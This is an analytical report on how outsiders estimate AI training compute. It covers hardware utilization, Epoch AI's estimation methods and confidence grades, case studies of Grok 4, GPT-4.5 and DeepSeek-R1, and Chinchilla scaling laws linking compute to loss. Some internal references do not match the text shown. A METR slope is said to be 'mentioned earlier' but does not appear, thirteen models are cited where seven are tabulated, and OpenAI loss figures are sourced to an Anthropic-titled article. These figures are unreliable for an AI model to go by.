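> MFU = tokens per second × model FLOP per token ÷ combined peak FLOP/s of the chips

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes 2 (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes 4.

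Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chips perform, including repeats. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later.

Suppose a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 5,000 tokens a second. Training takes 60 billion FLOP per token, or 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the MFU is 30%. If the chip also repeats the entire forward pass, it performs 80 billion FLOP per token and its HFU is 40%. The repeated work doesn't train the model any further, so an estimate of training compute should use MFU. Using HFU here would make it a third too high.

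Developers can also miscalculate their own MFU. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on 288 GPUs at Nvidia that reported an MFU of 54% because the training software used a formula that did not fit the model's design. Counters inside the chips measured about 26%, and the true MFU may have been lower still because the counters include repeated work.

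### Where the speed goes

Chips lose some of their speed waiting for numbers from memory. Multiplying large matrices uses each number many times, but other steps do little arithmetic on each number they fetch. Microsoft AI found one step that used only 10% of the available memory speed. Rewriting that step raised the figure to about 80% and made training 3% faster overall. Chips also slow down when they get hot or reach their power limit, while the rated peak assumes the highest clock speed.

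Chips also wait for each other, because after each step they have to combine their adjustments to the model. Good software sends much of this data while the chips are still calculating. At Reflection AI, one minor calculation occupied so many of each chip's processing units that it delayed communication, and replacing its code shortened each training step by 10%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the communication overhead of a common method at 10–15% on 64 GPUs, and says that scattering a job at random across a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower.

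Some developers divide a model's layers among groups of chips that pass work along like stations on an assembly line. The last group is idle at the start of a batch, and the first is idle at one point later on. With four groups and a batch cut into 12 pieces, each group works for 12 of every 15 steps and is idle 20% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives idle time of 15–25% for four groups.

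Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many subnetworks, or "experts", can lose utilization in two further ways. If some experts receive more tokens than others, the chips that hold them finish last while the other chips sit idle. The experts also tend to be small, and chips are less efficient at multiplying small matrices. When Microsoft AI went from 192 experts to 512, doubled the number that each token uses and doubled the cluster from 4,096 to 8,192 chips, utilization fell from 22% to about 16%. Better software then raised it to 20%.

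A developer may reasonably accept lower utilization in return for higher algorithmic efficiency. Microsoft AI estimates that its first design for these chips would have needed 1.69 times the training cost to match the final one, despite the final design's lower utilization.

MFU often leaves out time lost to failures. Reflection AI's pretraining run on 6,144 chips lasted 21.9 days and recovered from failures 103 times. The typical restart took 9.7 minutes to reach its first new step and another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it had fully recovered its speed. Steps that contributed to the final model took up 77% of the 21.9 days, a share engineers call goodput. Part of the loss came from 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for something else. After fixes, goodput rose to 92% for the last fifth of the steps. Microsoft AI reports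 90% for its run, counting slow periods as partly lost time.

During RL, most of the chips generate text, so memory speed limits them much more than in pretraining. Microsoft AI's largest RL job used 4,864 chips, of which 4,096 only generated text and 768 updated the model. Reflection AI used about 80% of the resources in its largest RL job to generate text.

If Microsoft AI's 768 chips reached the same 20% utilization as in pretraining, utilization for the whole RL job would be roughly 3%, counting only their work. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so including generation would raise the figure to about 4% if the company trained once on every token it generated, and somewhat higher if it discarded many attempts.

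### Published values

The table gives utilization as a percentage of the 16-bit peak. Midtraining is a later part of pretraining in which Reflection AI used much longer texts.

| Run | Chips | Number format | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI, earlier version | 4,096 GB200 | Mixed 8-, 16- and 32-bit | 22% |
| Microsoft AI, final version | 8,192 GB200 | Mixed 8-, 16- and 32-bit | About 20% |
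| Beam pretraining, at steady speed | 6,144 B300 | Mostly 16-bit | 21% |
| Beam pretraining, with slow periods after restarts | 6,144 B300 | Mostly 16-bit | 18% |
| Beam midtraining, texts of up to 32,000 tokens | Not given | Mostly 16-bit | 13.7% |
| Beam midtraining, texts of up to 512,000 tokens | Not given | Mostly 16-bit | 7.7% |

None of these figures includes the hours when training had stopped. For Beam, the missing step is easy to calculate, because the model activates 23.4 billion parameters per token and Reflection AI pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens:

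> Model computation: 6 × 23.4 × 10^9 × 23.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
>
> Chips at full speed: 6,144 × 21.9 days × 86,400 s × 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The ratio is about 13%. Outsiders need this figure because they usually know the length of a run only in calendar days. Someone who knew Beam's chips and dates and assumed a ratio of 40% would have overestimated its training compute by a factor of about three. That error is roughly the largest Epoch AI expects in its own estimates when utilization is the only unknown.

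The usual range of 30–50% therefore looks too high for recent mixture-of-experts models, at least as a percentage of the 16-bit peak. Nvidia has seen low utilization too. Pedersen and colleagues call 35–50% healthy, but training on a group of large Nvidia clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks. That average covers only the work with reported utilization, about a fifth of the total, and probably includes many small experiments that nobody had tuned. The 15–35% that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining fits the new reports better, although they chose it because the Chinese developers in their study used Nvidia's H800, which has the peak speed of an H100 but slower memory and connections.

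Formats with fewer bits make the percentages harder to interpret. Microsoft AI did part of its arithmetic in 8 bits, for which the chip's rated speed is twice as high, but still calculated utilization against the 16-bit peak. Its 20% would be 10% if measured against the 8-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that utilization can exceed 100% of the 16-bit peak with 4-bit training.

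Epoch AI found a slight upward trend in utilization of 1.1x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0x to 1.2x. At that rate, utilization would rise from 30% to 40% in three years. But the trend is based on only 22 models, the interval includes zero growth, and Epoch AI left utilization out of its breakdown of what drives training compute. The 2026 reports suggest a decline, though they cover only two developers, too few to establish one. An analyst therefore has no good reason to raise the assumed utilization every year.

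### Grok 4

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. It also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, which is equivalent to 100,000 chips for 103 days. An H100's 16-bit peak is 0.989 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so the two estimates together imply a utilization:

> 246,000,000 hours × 3,600 s × 0.989 × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP
>
> 5 × 10^26 ÷ 8.8 × 10^26 ≈ 57%

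Against the 8-bit peak, the figure is about 28%.

Both percentages are estimates. Epoch AI started from what was known about the training of the previous model, Grok 3, and assumed how much xAI had scaled it up. It warns that both the FLOP and the chip-hours depend largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* quotes Musk as saying that Grok 3's pretraining had used ten times the compute of Grok 2. Ten times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2 is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but its estimate for Grok 3 is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 50% higher.

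The implied 57% is suspiciously high. It is above the usual range and almost three times what Microsoft AI and Reflection AI achieved, and any RL in the run should have lowered the average. Training in 8 bits could explain part of the gap. Otherwise, xAI used more chip-hours or performed fewer FLOP than Epoch AI thinks. At 30% of the 16-bit peak, the same chip-hours would give 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about half the published estimate.

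Epoch AI's figure of 310 GWh for the electricity comes from the same chip-hours:

> 246,000,000 hours × 0.7 kW = 172 GWh for the chips at full rated power
>
> 172 GWh × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 315 GWh

The factor of 2.03 accounts for the rest of the computing hardware, 1.2 is the assumed PUE, and 0.75 is the typical power draw during training as a fraction of the peak. The small difference from 310 is probably due to rounding.

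This calculation doesn't use the number of FLOP, so it can't check the figure of 5 × 10^26. Metering the electricity wouldn't confirm that figure either, because chips can draw three quarters of their peak power while doing useful work at a much smaller fraction of their peak speed. Moving data and repeating calculations also take power.

### The size of the error

If a developer has disclosed nothing about its pretraining, a reasonable central estimate is 25% of the chips' 16-bit peak, averaged over calendar time. The true figure has perhaps a 90% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of that, between 14% and 45%. Microsoft AI's run, at about 18% after accounting for lost time, is inside this range. The range was set to leave Beam just outside, on the assumption that leading developers lose less time to failures than a company training its first open model.

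Epoch AI's method converts a site's power into an 8-bit speed, and the matching utilization is 12.5%. Using 25% instead would double the estimate.

The error factor for utilization is smaller than those for the share of chips (3), the length of pretraining (2) and an unknown chip type (2). Utilization varies less because waiting and communication keep it well below the peak, and cost keeps it from falling far. A developer whose utilization drops from 20% to 10% must pay for twice as much chip-time to train the same model. Microsoft AI treated a drop in speed as an incident to fix, even if the job was still running.

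The share of peak speed achieved during RL is much less certain. Denain and Wu's two ranges for it together run from 1% to 20%, or a factor of 4.5 on either side of the geometric midpoint. If a developer used half of a model's chip-time for pretraining at 25% and half for RL at 4%, the average would be slightly under 15%. The central estimate of 25% therefore applies only to pretraining, and estimates for a period that may include RL need a lower figure and a wider range.

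## How outside estimates of training compute have compared with disclosed figures

Multiplying the terms of the formula gives an estimate of training compute, which can be checked against figures that come out later. Few such comparisons are possible, because leading developers rarely publish their training compute, and those that do usually publish it along with the model, before any outsider has made an estimate.

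### Three ways to estimate training compute

An analyst who starts from a data center has to estimate training compute from chips, time and utilization. If the developer has published the model's parameter count and the number of training tokens, it is quicker to multiply these two figures together and then by 6 FLOP, as in the Beam estimate above.

Epoch AI prefers to estimate training compute from parameter and token counts because this doesn't require a guess about hardware utilization. For example, Microsoft AI reports that the base model behind MAI-Thinking-1 uses 34.7 billion parameters per token and that it trained the model on 33.55 trillion tokens. At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to about 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

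In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters active for each token count toward training compute. A leaked description of GPT-4, summarized on a web page called *GPT 4*, gives 1.8 trillion parameters and 13 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those figures is 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but the leaked total is 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies that only about 276 billion parameters were active for each token. An analyst who used the full parameter count would overestimate training compute by a factor of 6.5.

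DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 to try both methods. The model's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens imply 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, the run took about 2.66 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, so utilization was around 23% of the 8-bit peak. An analyst who knew the exact chip-hours but assumed 40% utilization would have estimated 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 1.7 times the figure from parameters and tokens.

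The remaining method estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI uses models with known compute to fit an S-shaped curve relating score to compute. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the model's score and takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI left out models whose compute it knew and estimated their compute using curves fitted to the rest.

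| Model left out | Actual compute (10^24 FLOP) | Estimate (10^24 FLOP) | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 | 15 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38 | 26 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest model | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle model | 6.3 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, largest model | 38 | 46 | 1.2 |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, probably because DeepSeek's training methods were unusually efficient. This method overestimates compute for developers that use it more efficiently. The same effect made some people doubt DeepSeek's figures for V3, which outperformed a Llama model trained with about twice as much compute.

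Compute estimates derived from benchmark scores can't be used to predict a model's ability. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Putting that figure into a curve relating compute to scores would give back roughly the same scores, which would look like a successful prediction. Epoch AI therefore tells users to exclude such estimates from any study of compute and benchmarks. The estimates remain useful for other questions, such as how many chips Anthropic needed.

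Epoch AI also does not apply the method to reasoning models, which use extra computation when they answer. It left out Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model was newer than the models the curves were based on, so better training methods would have made the estimate of its compute too high.

### Epoch AI's confidence grades

The three grades in Epoch AI's database, with their 90% ranges, depend on how much the analyst had to assume:

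- Confident means within a factor of 3. The developer has reported the details, or the analyst had to assume only something like utilization.
- Likely means within a factor of 10. One example is MedBERT, a medical language model. Its developers reported a week on a single chip but not the number format, which could change the answer by a factor of 4.
- Speculative means within a factor of about 31. These estimates rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for things the developer has not reported, such as the hardware and the length of training.

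A model's grade covers its compute, parameter count and amount of training data together, and reflects whichever is least certain. The grade can therefore be poor even if the compute is fairly well known.

Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP uses slightly different labels: high-precision, low-precision and speculative. Of the 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, nine are low-precision, ten are speculative and none is high-precision. For eight of the ten speculative models, Epoch AI gives no figure, only its belief that they exceed 10^25 FLOP. One of the other two is Claude Opus 4, estimated at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. None of the leading models of 2026 is on the list. Most of them would be speculative by Epoch AI's criteria, because their developers have not fully reported the hardware and training time.

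Some of the labels are debatable. GPT-4 is labeled low-precision on the list, but Epoch AI's documentation uses it as an example of a speculative estimate. A factor of 31 in each direction would put GPT-4 between 7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the top of that range is above Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The range is too wide if the leaked details are even roughly right. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a copy of the leak, gives a utilization of 32% to 36%, so the same chips running at full speed could have reached only about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

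The high-precision label for Grok 3, on the other hand, looks generous. The estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP relies partly on statements by xAI and Elon Musk. Transformer reports that some outsiders put the training run at 10^27 FLOP and others put it closer to 10^26.

### Estimates that can be checked

Comparing an outside estimate with a disclosed figure is a fair test only if the estimate came first, because an analyst who knows the figure can adjust the assumptions to match it. Only three models have such an estimate, and the evidence for two of them is weak.

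| Model | Date of estimate | Estimate | Later figure | Estimate ÷ later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023, apparently before the July leak | 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP (leak) | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Less than 10^26 FLOP (Anthropic) | More than 1, perhaps 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, all training | Early 2025 | 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 |
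| DeepSeek-R1, cost of training after V3 | Early 2025 | $1 million | $294,000 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | Early 2025 | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | About 6 × 10^21 FLOP | About 100 |

The GPT-4 estimate comes from a calculation posted online, which assumed that 25,000 A100 chips, a number from a bank's research note, ran for 90 days at half their peak speed. The leaked figures, which trace back to SemiAnalysis' *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure*, give the same number of chips and almost the same duration, so nearly all of the estimate's error came from the assumed utilization. However, the leaked figures were not officially disclosed, and they may come from the same sources as the bank's number. Epoch AI's own estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't count as a separate success because it also relies on secondhand reports.

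Estimating GPT-4's training compute to within a factor of 3 was fairly easy. In 2024 Epoch AI checked how well growth trends would have predicted the training compute of the largest models. Using only data from before GPT-3, it would have expected growth of between 3x and 7x a year. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, those rates give between 6.5 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Someone who knew nothing about GPT-4 except its release date could have taken the geometric mean of that range and almost exactly matched the leaked figure.

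The writer Ethan Mollick had apparently described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10^26 FLOP model. According to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, Anthropic then said that it was not a 10^26 FLOP model and that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI converts that cost into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and uses 3.4 × 10^25 as its estimate. If that estimate is right, Mollick's figure was about three times too high, but Anthropic's statement only establishes that it was too high.

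Most other well-known models can't be used for this comparison. Google has not disclosed a figure to compare with Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^25 operations for Gemini Ultra. The estimates for Llama 3.1 405B in the benchmark test were made after Meta had published its figure. DeepSeek-V3, MAI-Thinking-1 and Reflection AI's Beam came with enough detail to calculate their training compute immediately, so nobody had to guess. The estimate for Grok 3 is based partly on the same statements that would be needed to check it.

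### A hundredfold error in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented case. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to V3, and released it in January 2025 without saying how much computation this took. Epoch AI estimated the amount for R1-Zero, the version that came from reinforcement learning alone:

> 8,000 steps × 65,536 answers per step × 4,000 tokens per answer × 37 × 10^9 parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

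Epoch AI read the number of steps and the average answer length from DeepSeek's charts. It had to take the number of answers per step from an earlier DeepSeek project. It called this figure its biggest source of uncertainty and thought the true number could easily be half as large.

The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives 32 questions per step with 16 answers each, or 512 answers per step, over 10,400 steps. Assuming the same average answer length, the total is about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, a hundredth of the estimate. The comparison is inexact because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length late in the run and the answers became much longer. But even if answers averaged 16,000 tokens, the estimate would be more than ten times too high.

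Epoch AI's cost estimate of $1 million was much closer, at 3.4 times the $294,000 reported in Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek*. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for 198 hours on R1-Zero and another 80 hours on R1, plus about 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data, which comes to $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

The cost estimate was more accurate than the computation estimate because two errors partly canceled. Epoch AI assumed far too many operations, but it also assumed that the chips would run at 23% utilization, as in pretraining. The disclosed numbers imply a utilization of only about 1% if answers averaged 4,000 tokens, or several percent if they were much longer. Epoch AI had considered a utilization of about 5% and dismissed it as unrealistic.

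Someone watching a data center would instead know the chip-hours and have to infer the number of operations. Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 chip-hours. If the observer assumed that the chips ran at 12.5% of their peak 8-bit speed, which is reasonable for pretraining, the estimate would be 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP. That would be about 11 times too high if the model's answers were 4,000 tokens long.

None of this made much difference to the estimate of R1's total training compute. Pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and even Epoch AI's estimate for reinforcement learning added less than a fifth to that. A hundredfold error in estimating reinforcement learning compute would matter far more for a 2026 model that uses as much of it as pretraining compute.

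### GPT-4.5

OpenAI has published neither the size of GPT-4.5 nor its training compute, and the available methods give very different answers. For a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. These are the 10th and 90th percentiles of what it considers plausible. It based the number of chips on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and on another group's estimate. The middle of each range on a logarithmic scale is 63,000 chips and 122 days. At 40% utilization, that gives:

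> 63,000 × 122 days × 86,400 s × 0.989 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI's list of large models puts the training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the hardware estimate. Low utilization alone probably doesn't explain the gap. At 25% utilization, the hardware estimate is still 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. To match the listed figure, the chips would have had to average about 10% of their peak speed, lower than the 13% at Reflection AI after all of its restarts. Utilization of 21% would be enough, but only if the number of chips and the length of the run were both at the bottom of their estimated ranges.

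The likelier explanation is that the two numbers come from different methods. The entry for GPT-4.5 is in a group that starts with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the explanation given there is that Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores. This method would tend to underestimate GPT-4.5's compute, because many people found the model's performance disappointing for its size. GPT-4.5 was also larger than the models with known compute, the largest of which in the benchmark test was Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Estimates near the top of an S-shaped curve are fragile because a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute.

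Other evidence favors the hardware estimate. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* infers from a remark by OpenAI that GPT-4.5 took possibly ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, whereas the ratio on Epoch AI's list is only 1.7. Epoch AI was also confident that GPT-4.5 used more compute than GPT-5. It would have had little reason for that confidence if it believed its list's figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, because its median estimate for GPT-5 is close to that, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and very uncertain.

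Epoch AI's cost figures don't resolve the discrepancy between the hardware estimate and the figure on the list. In a footnote to its article on the two models, Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million. That fits the hardware estimate, which comes to roughly $390 million at Epoch AI's rental prices. But an illustration in the main text uses $200 million for pretraining. The figure on the list would imply less than $100 million at 40% utilization.

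A range of 1.6 to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP is therefore a better central estimate than the one on the list. It moves the model from below the common threshold of 10^26 FLOP to above it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects ten models above that threshold by 2026, so one uncertain entry can change the count by a tenth.

### Filings and regulators

Stock-market filings in 2026 have given outsiders new numbers, but mostly for spending and power. Even with MiniMax's and Z.ai's filings, Denain and Wu had to estimate the FLOP for some of the models. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) reports that SpaceX's filing gives about 1 gigawatt for the two Colossus sites together and states that the next generation of Grok should reach "multiple trillions of parameters". That description is compatible with a very wide range of training compute unless the number of active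 parameters and the amount of training text are also known.

European rules could eventually produce better data. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the AI Act include an annex on how developers should calculate training compute, either from hardware or from the model's architecture. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the calculation must be accurate to within 30%. Models above 10^25 FLOP face extra obligations. Developers of the largest models should therefore have far more precise figures than any outsider, but these figures will help outsiders only if someone publishes them. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still knew of no training run larger than Grok 4's.

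### Whether the stated ranges are right

The sample is too small to tell whether Epoch AI's 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time. No case in the table compares a graded entry for a closed model with a figure from its developer. Even three such comparisons would be weak evidence. There would be a 73% chance of all three true values falling inside their ranges if the ranges were right 90% of the time, and still a 34% chance if they were right only 70% of the time. Thirty comparisons would start to be informative, since the expected number of misses would be 3 in the first case and 9 in the second.

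All seven estimates in the benchmark test were within a factor of 10 of the disclosed figures, and five were within a factor of 3. For that method, the label "likely" looks cautious and "confident" would be too optimistic. But the test used open models, and several of the results come from the same model family.

Disclosed figures come mostly from open models, whose training compute is probably easier to estimate. Their developers publish parameter counts and the amount of training data, so analysts can calculate the number of operations without knowing which chips were used. Accurate estimates for these models are therefore only weak evidence that estimates based on data centers are accurate. Leading closed models are also larger and newer than the models with known compute, and more of their training is reinforcement learning, for which the only available check found an error of a factor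 of about 100.

Most of the errors so far have been overestimates, including those for GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and five of the seven models in the benchmark test. Assuming too much utilization or too little algorithmic efficiency would make an estimate too high. GPT-4.5 is probably an exception, and the cases are too few and too varied to justify a standard correction.

When a closed model's training compute is estimated only from benchmark scores, an analyst should allow for an error of at least a factor of 5 at 90% confidence, because that was the upper end in a test on models that were easier to estimate. If reliable reports give the chips used and the training dates, as they do for GPT-4, a factor of 3 is reasonable for pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning compute needs a separate estimate with a much wider range.

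## From training compute to pretraining loss

An analyst who has estimated pretraining compute can then use scaling laws to work out how well a model trained with that much compute predicts text. Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to many training runs of different sizes.

### The Chinchilla formula

For a fixed training method, the usual formula is:

> L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the pretraining loss on a particular test text.
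- N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable: nobody can be certain which word follows "My brother's name is".
- A and a describe the loss that comes from limited model size. A sets how large this part is, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
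- B and b do the same for limited data.

The part of the loss above E is the reducible loss, since a bigger model or more data can lower it.

DeepMind fitted this formula in 2022 to more than 400 language models and used the results to design a model called Chinchilla. In 2024 Epoch AI reconstructed the data points from a chart in DeepMind's paper and found that the published constants did not fit them well. Its own fit to the same points came out differently:

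| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2022 | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the best choice under the 2022 constants is 117 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.85. Under the 2024 constants, it is 312 billion parameters and 5.3 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.91. The 2024 choice uses 17 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 that DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

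### Errors in compute shrink on the way to loss

The pretraining compute C is about 6 × N × D. With C fixed, a developer who makes the model larger has to train it on less text. At the best balance, a small shift in either direction gains as much from one term as it loses from the other, which requires:

> a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Combining the two equations shows that N should grow as C^(b/(a+b)) and D as C^(a/(a+b)). Both parts of the reducible loss then shrink at the same rate:

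> L − E = K × C^(−ab/(a+b))

K is a constant, and the exponent ab/(a+b) is 0.154 with the 2022 constants and 0.178 with those from 2024. Tripling the compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 3^−0.154 or 3^−0.178, a drop of 16% or 18%. Cutting the compute to a third raises it by 18% or 22%. The total loss changes by a smaller percentage. At 10^25 FLOP, tripling the compute lowers it from 1.912 to 1.895 under the 2024 fit.

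A recent correction to an outside estimate shows the same effect. In a reply on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov revises his guess for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per active parameter, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, he moved to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. The revision cuts the estimated compute by a factor of four but raises the predicted reducible loss by only 24% under the 2024 fit.

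Using the same arithmetic to infer compute from loss gives a poor estimate, even when the loss is known exactly. Compute varies as the reducible loss to the power of −5.6 (1 ÷ 0.178), so an error of 10% in the reducible loss becomes a factor of 1.7 in compute. At 10^25 FLOP, an error of 1% in the total loss becomes a factor of almost three. The reducible loss is the total loss minus E, so errors in E also affect the estimate. If E were off by 0.03, roughly the standard error Epoch AI gave for it, the inferred compute would be off by a factor of about five in one direction and more than eight in the other.

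### What an outsider would have to guess

The formula for C assumes that developers balance model size and data to get the lowest loss. In practice they usually train a smaller model on more text, because smaller models cost less to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that leading models are overtrained by up to 100 times relative to the Chinchilla optimum. If that means 100 times as many tokens per parameter, a run of 10^25 FLOP would train 31 billion parameters on 53 trillion tokens. Its reducible loss would be 35% higher than at the best balance, the same as for a balanced run with less than a fifth of the compute. Tenfold overtraining raises the loss much less, by as much as cutting a balanced run's compute by a bit over a third. Reflection AI's Beam had about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, some 60 times the balanced ratio, so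 the 100-fold case is realistic.

For mixture-of-experts models, it is unclear whether N should count all the parameters or only those active for each token, because the formula comes from models that use all their parameters for every token. With the leaked figures for GPT-4, the 2024 fit predicts a reducible loss of 0.084 if N counts only active parameters and 0.060 if it counts all of them. The right value is probably between the two, but the difference is equivalent to a factor of about seven in compute.

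The training data also matters, and developers say little about it. Patel and Han trained small models on public datasets from different years and found that the improvement in data between 2019 and 2025 was worth a 12-fold increase in compute. They had to compare the models by benchmark scores because loss on a fixed text is not a fair way to compare models trained on different data.

Finally, the constants in a scaling law depend on the text used to measure loss. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP and found that the average loss on a mixed test set can follow a clean trend while the gaps in loss between kinds of text change with scale. A law fitted to web pages may therefore have the wrong exponent for computer code.

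An analyst who knows the pretraining compute but none of these other details could reasonably assume an error factor of about 1.4 for the reducible loss. That would be equivalent to an error factor of 6 or 7 in compute, far more than the typical error in utilization. This uncertainty partly overlaps with uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency, so an analyst who includes both in full would count the overlap twice.

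### OpenAI's loss since 2022

Until November 2026, outsiders had almost no losses from leading closed models to compare with such predictions. Then OpenAI released the losses for its base models, the versions before later training. Pachocki wanted developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards, and acknowledged that publishing it would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which was never on the internet for a model to memorize. According to Lockwood's notes, OpenAI staff discussing GPT-4.5 had already called the company's internal code its best test of this kind, so OpenAI did not pick it to suit the 2026 results.

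The values below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and, for the models after GPT-4, from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet.

| OpenAI model | Date | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
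| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

All of these are far below 1.69, the lower of the two values for E in the Chinchilla fits. The formula could still hold, since code is more predictable than ordinary web text, but nobody can use the published constants to predict OpenAI's numbers. E for this test is unknown. If the compute exponent of 0.178 still applied, the drop from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would equal the effect of 12 times as much compute if E were 0.5, 35 times if it were 0.6 and almost 900 times if it were 0.7.

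METR's analysis leaves out the unreleased model and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Their slopes are the 0.022 and 0.156 a year mentioned earlier, a ratio of 7.1. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, gives METR's range for the ratio as roughly four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The 13 models also provide fewer than 13 independent results. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss and o3's is only 0.002 lower, which is consistent with SemiAnalysis's report that the three share a base model.

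### Is the break real?

Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. A small sample makes every score less certain, but OpenAI tested all the models on the same code, so much of that error should cancel when comparing them.

He also mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but he may not have corrected for this. If the new method needed 2% fewer tokens for the same code, the loss per token would rise by about 0.018 with no change in the model's ability to predict, which is most of a year's progress at the early rate. An uncorrected change would therefore make progress before 2026 look slower than it was, and the acceleration look larger. But it could hardly explain the drop in 2026, which is many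 times bigger.

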